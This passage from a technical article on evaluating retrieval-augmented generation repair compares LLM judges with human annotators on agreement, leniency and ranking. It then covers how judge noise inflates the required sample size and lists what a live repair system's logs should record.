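A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Gemma's verdicts matched the human labels on about 81% of answers. Chance alone would produce about 80% agreement, because annotators had marked 81% of these answers as faulty and Gemma labelled nearly all of them faulty. Gemma's kappa is therefore (0.809 − 0.803)/(1 − 0.803), or about 0.03.

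Errors that RAGTruth's annotators missed may explain some of the judges' disagreement with the human labels, but not why the judges also disagreed with each other, with kappas of 0.072 to 0.481. The judges still ranked the repair methods alike, so their verdicts are better evidence of which method leaves less unsupported content than of how much each method leaves.

#### Judges compared with people

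Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern on a larger scale in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, where they compared GPT-4o with NIST's assessors on 6,742 pairs of a sentence and its cited passage. GPT-4o and the assessors chose the same one of three support labels for only 56% of the pairs, but they ranked the competing systems similarly, with a Kendall's tau above 0.79, where 1 means an identical order. The next year, Upadhyay and colleagues also found good agreement on rankings with the open model GPT-OSS-120B, but more variation on individual topics.

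Another person re-examined 537 of the pairs on which GPT-4o and an assessor disagreed, and agreed with GPT-4o about half the time and with the assessor about a third of the time. Some assessors had missed a supporting statement in the middle of a passage, and others may have relied on what they already knew about the topic. At least two people should therefore label any sample used to check a judge, without seeing the judge's verdicts or knowing which version of the system wrote the answer.

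Judges can also be too lenient or too strict. GPT-4o found no support in 18% of the TREC pairs, compared with 35% for the assessors. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal answers, the judge was stricter than people, rejecting 15% of the answers they accepted and accepting about 3% of those they rejected.

The choice of annotator also affects measured agreement. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three judges agreed with one annotator on 90.1% to 95.0% of claims and with another on 80.4% to 90.2%. The annotators labelled different samples, so differences between the claims may explain part of the gap.

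An AI judge and human raters can give similar average scores while disagreeing about individual answers. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 and human raters gave a university policy assistant almost the same average score for groundedness, 1.67 and 1.63 out of 2. Their kappa was 0.400, so they often disagreed about which answers were grounded. For correctness, kappa was 0.144, and GPT-5.4 gave higher scores than the human raters.

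Judges seem to assess correctness more reliably when they can compare each answer with a reference. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models this way on 1,994 answers. Human annotators had an average kappa of 0.801 with each other, and 27 of the models performed about as well or better. Llama-3.1-70B reached 0.798, far above its 0.203 in Mulakkayala and colleagues' study of support. The datasets differ, but comparing two short answers is probably much easier than checking every claim in a long answer against its source.

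#### The cost of an unreliable judge

Random mistakes by the judge make a real gain harder to detect. If the judge scores 10% of answers wrongly, with independent errors before and after repair, System B's three-point gain would appear as 2.4 points on average, and the share of results that appear to change would rise from 11% to 25%. By Kotawala's formula, the test would then need about 3,400 questions instead of 950.

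Local repair can avoid much of this effort. If repair left an answer unchanged, the tester can reuse the first verdict, so the judge's inconsistency isn't mistaken for an effect of the repair. People can then read the edited answers themselves. If the system edited 200 of 1,000 answers, scoring both versions of those 200 is enough to fill in the two table rows that McNemar's test uses.

### What to log in use

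Results can change after launch as the documents, models and questions change. Murugaraj and colleagues' log records each proposed repair, the cases it affects, the approved settings, the time and the developer's decision. A live repair system should keep at least:

- the question, the original answer, the retrieved passages, and the versions of the models, prompts and document index
- each flag, with the verifier's score and the passages it checked
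- every new query and what it returned, including searches that found nothing
- the text before and after each edit, with the passage that justified the change
- the final verdict, whether the system declined to answer, and the time and cost
- corrections from users, and human checks of a random sample of answers that includes some with no flags, since the flags can't reveal what the checker missed
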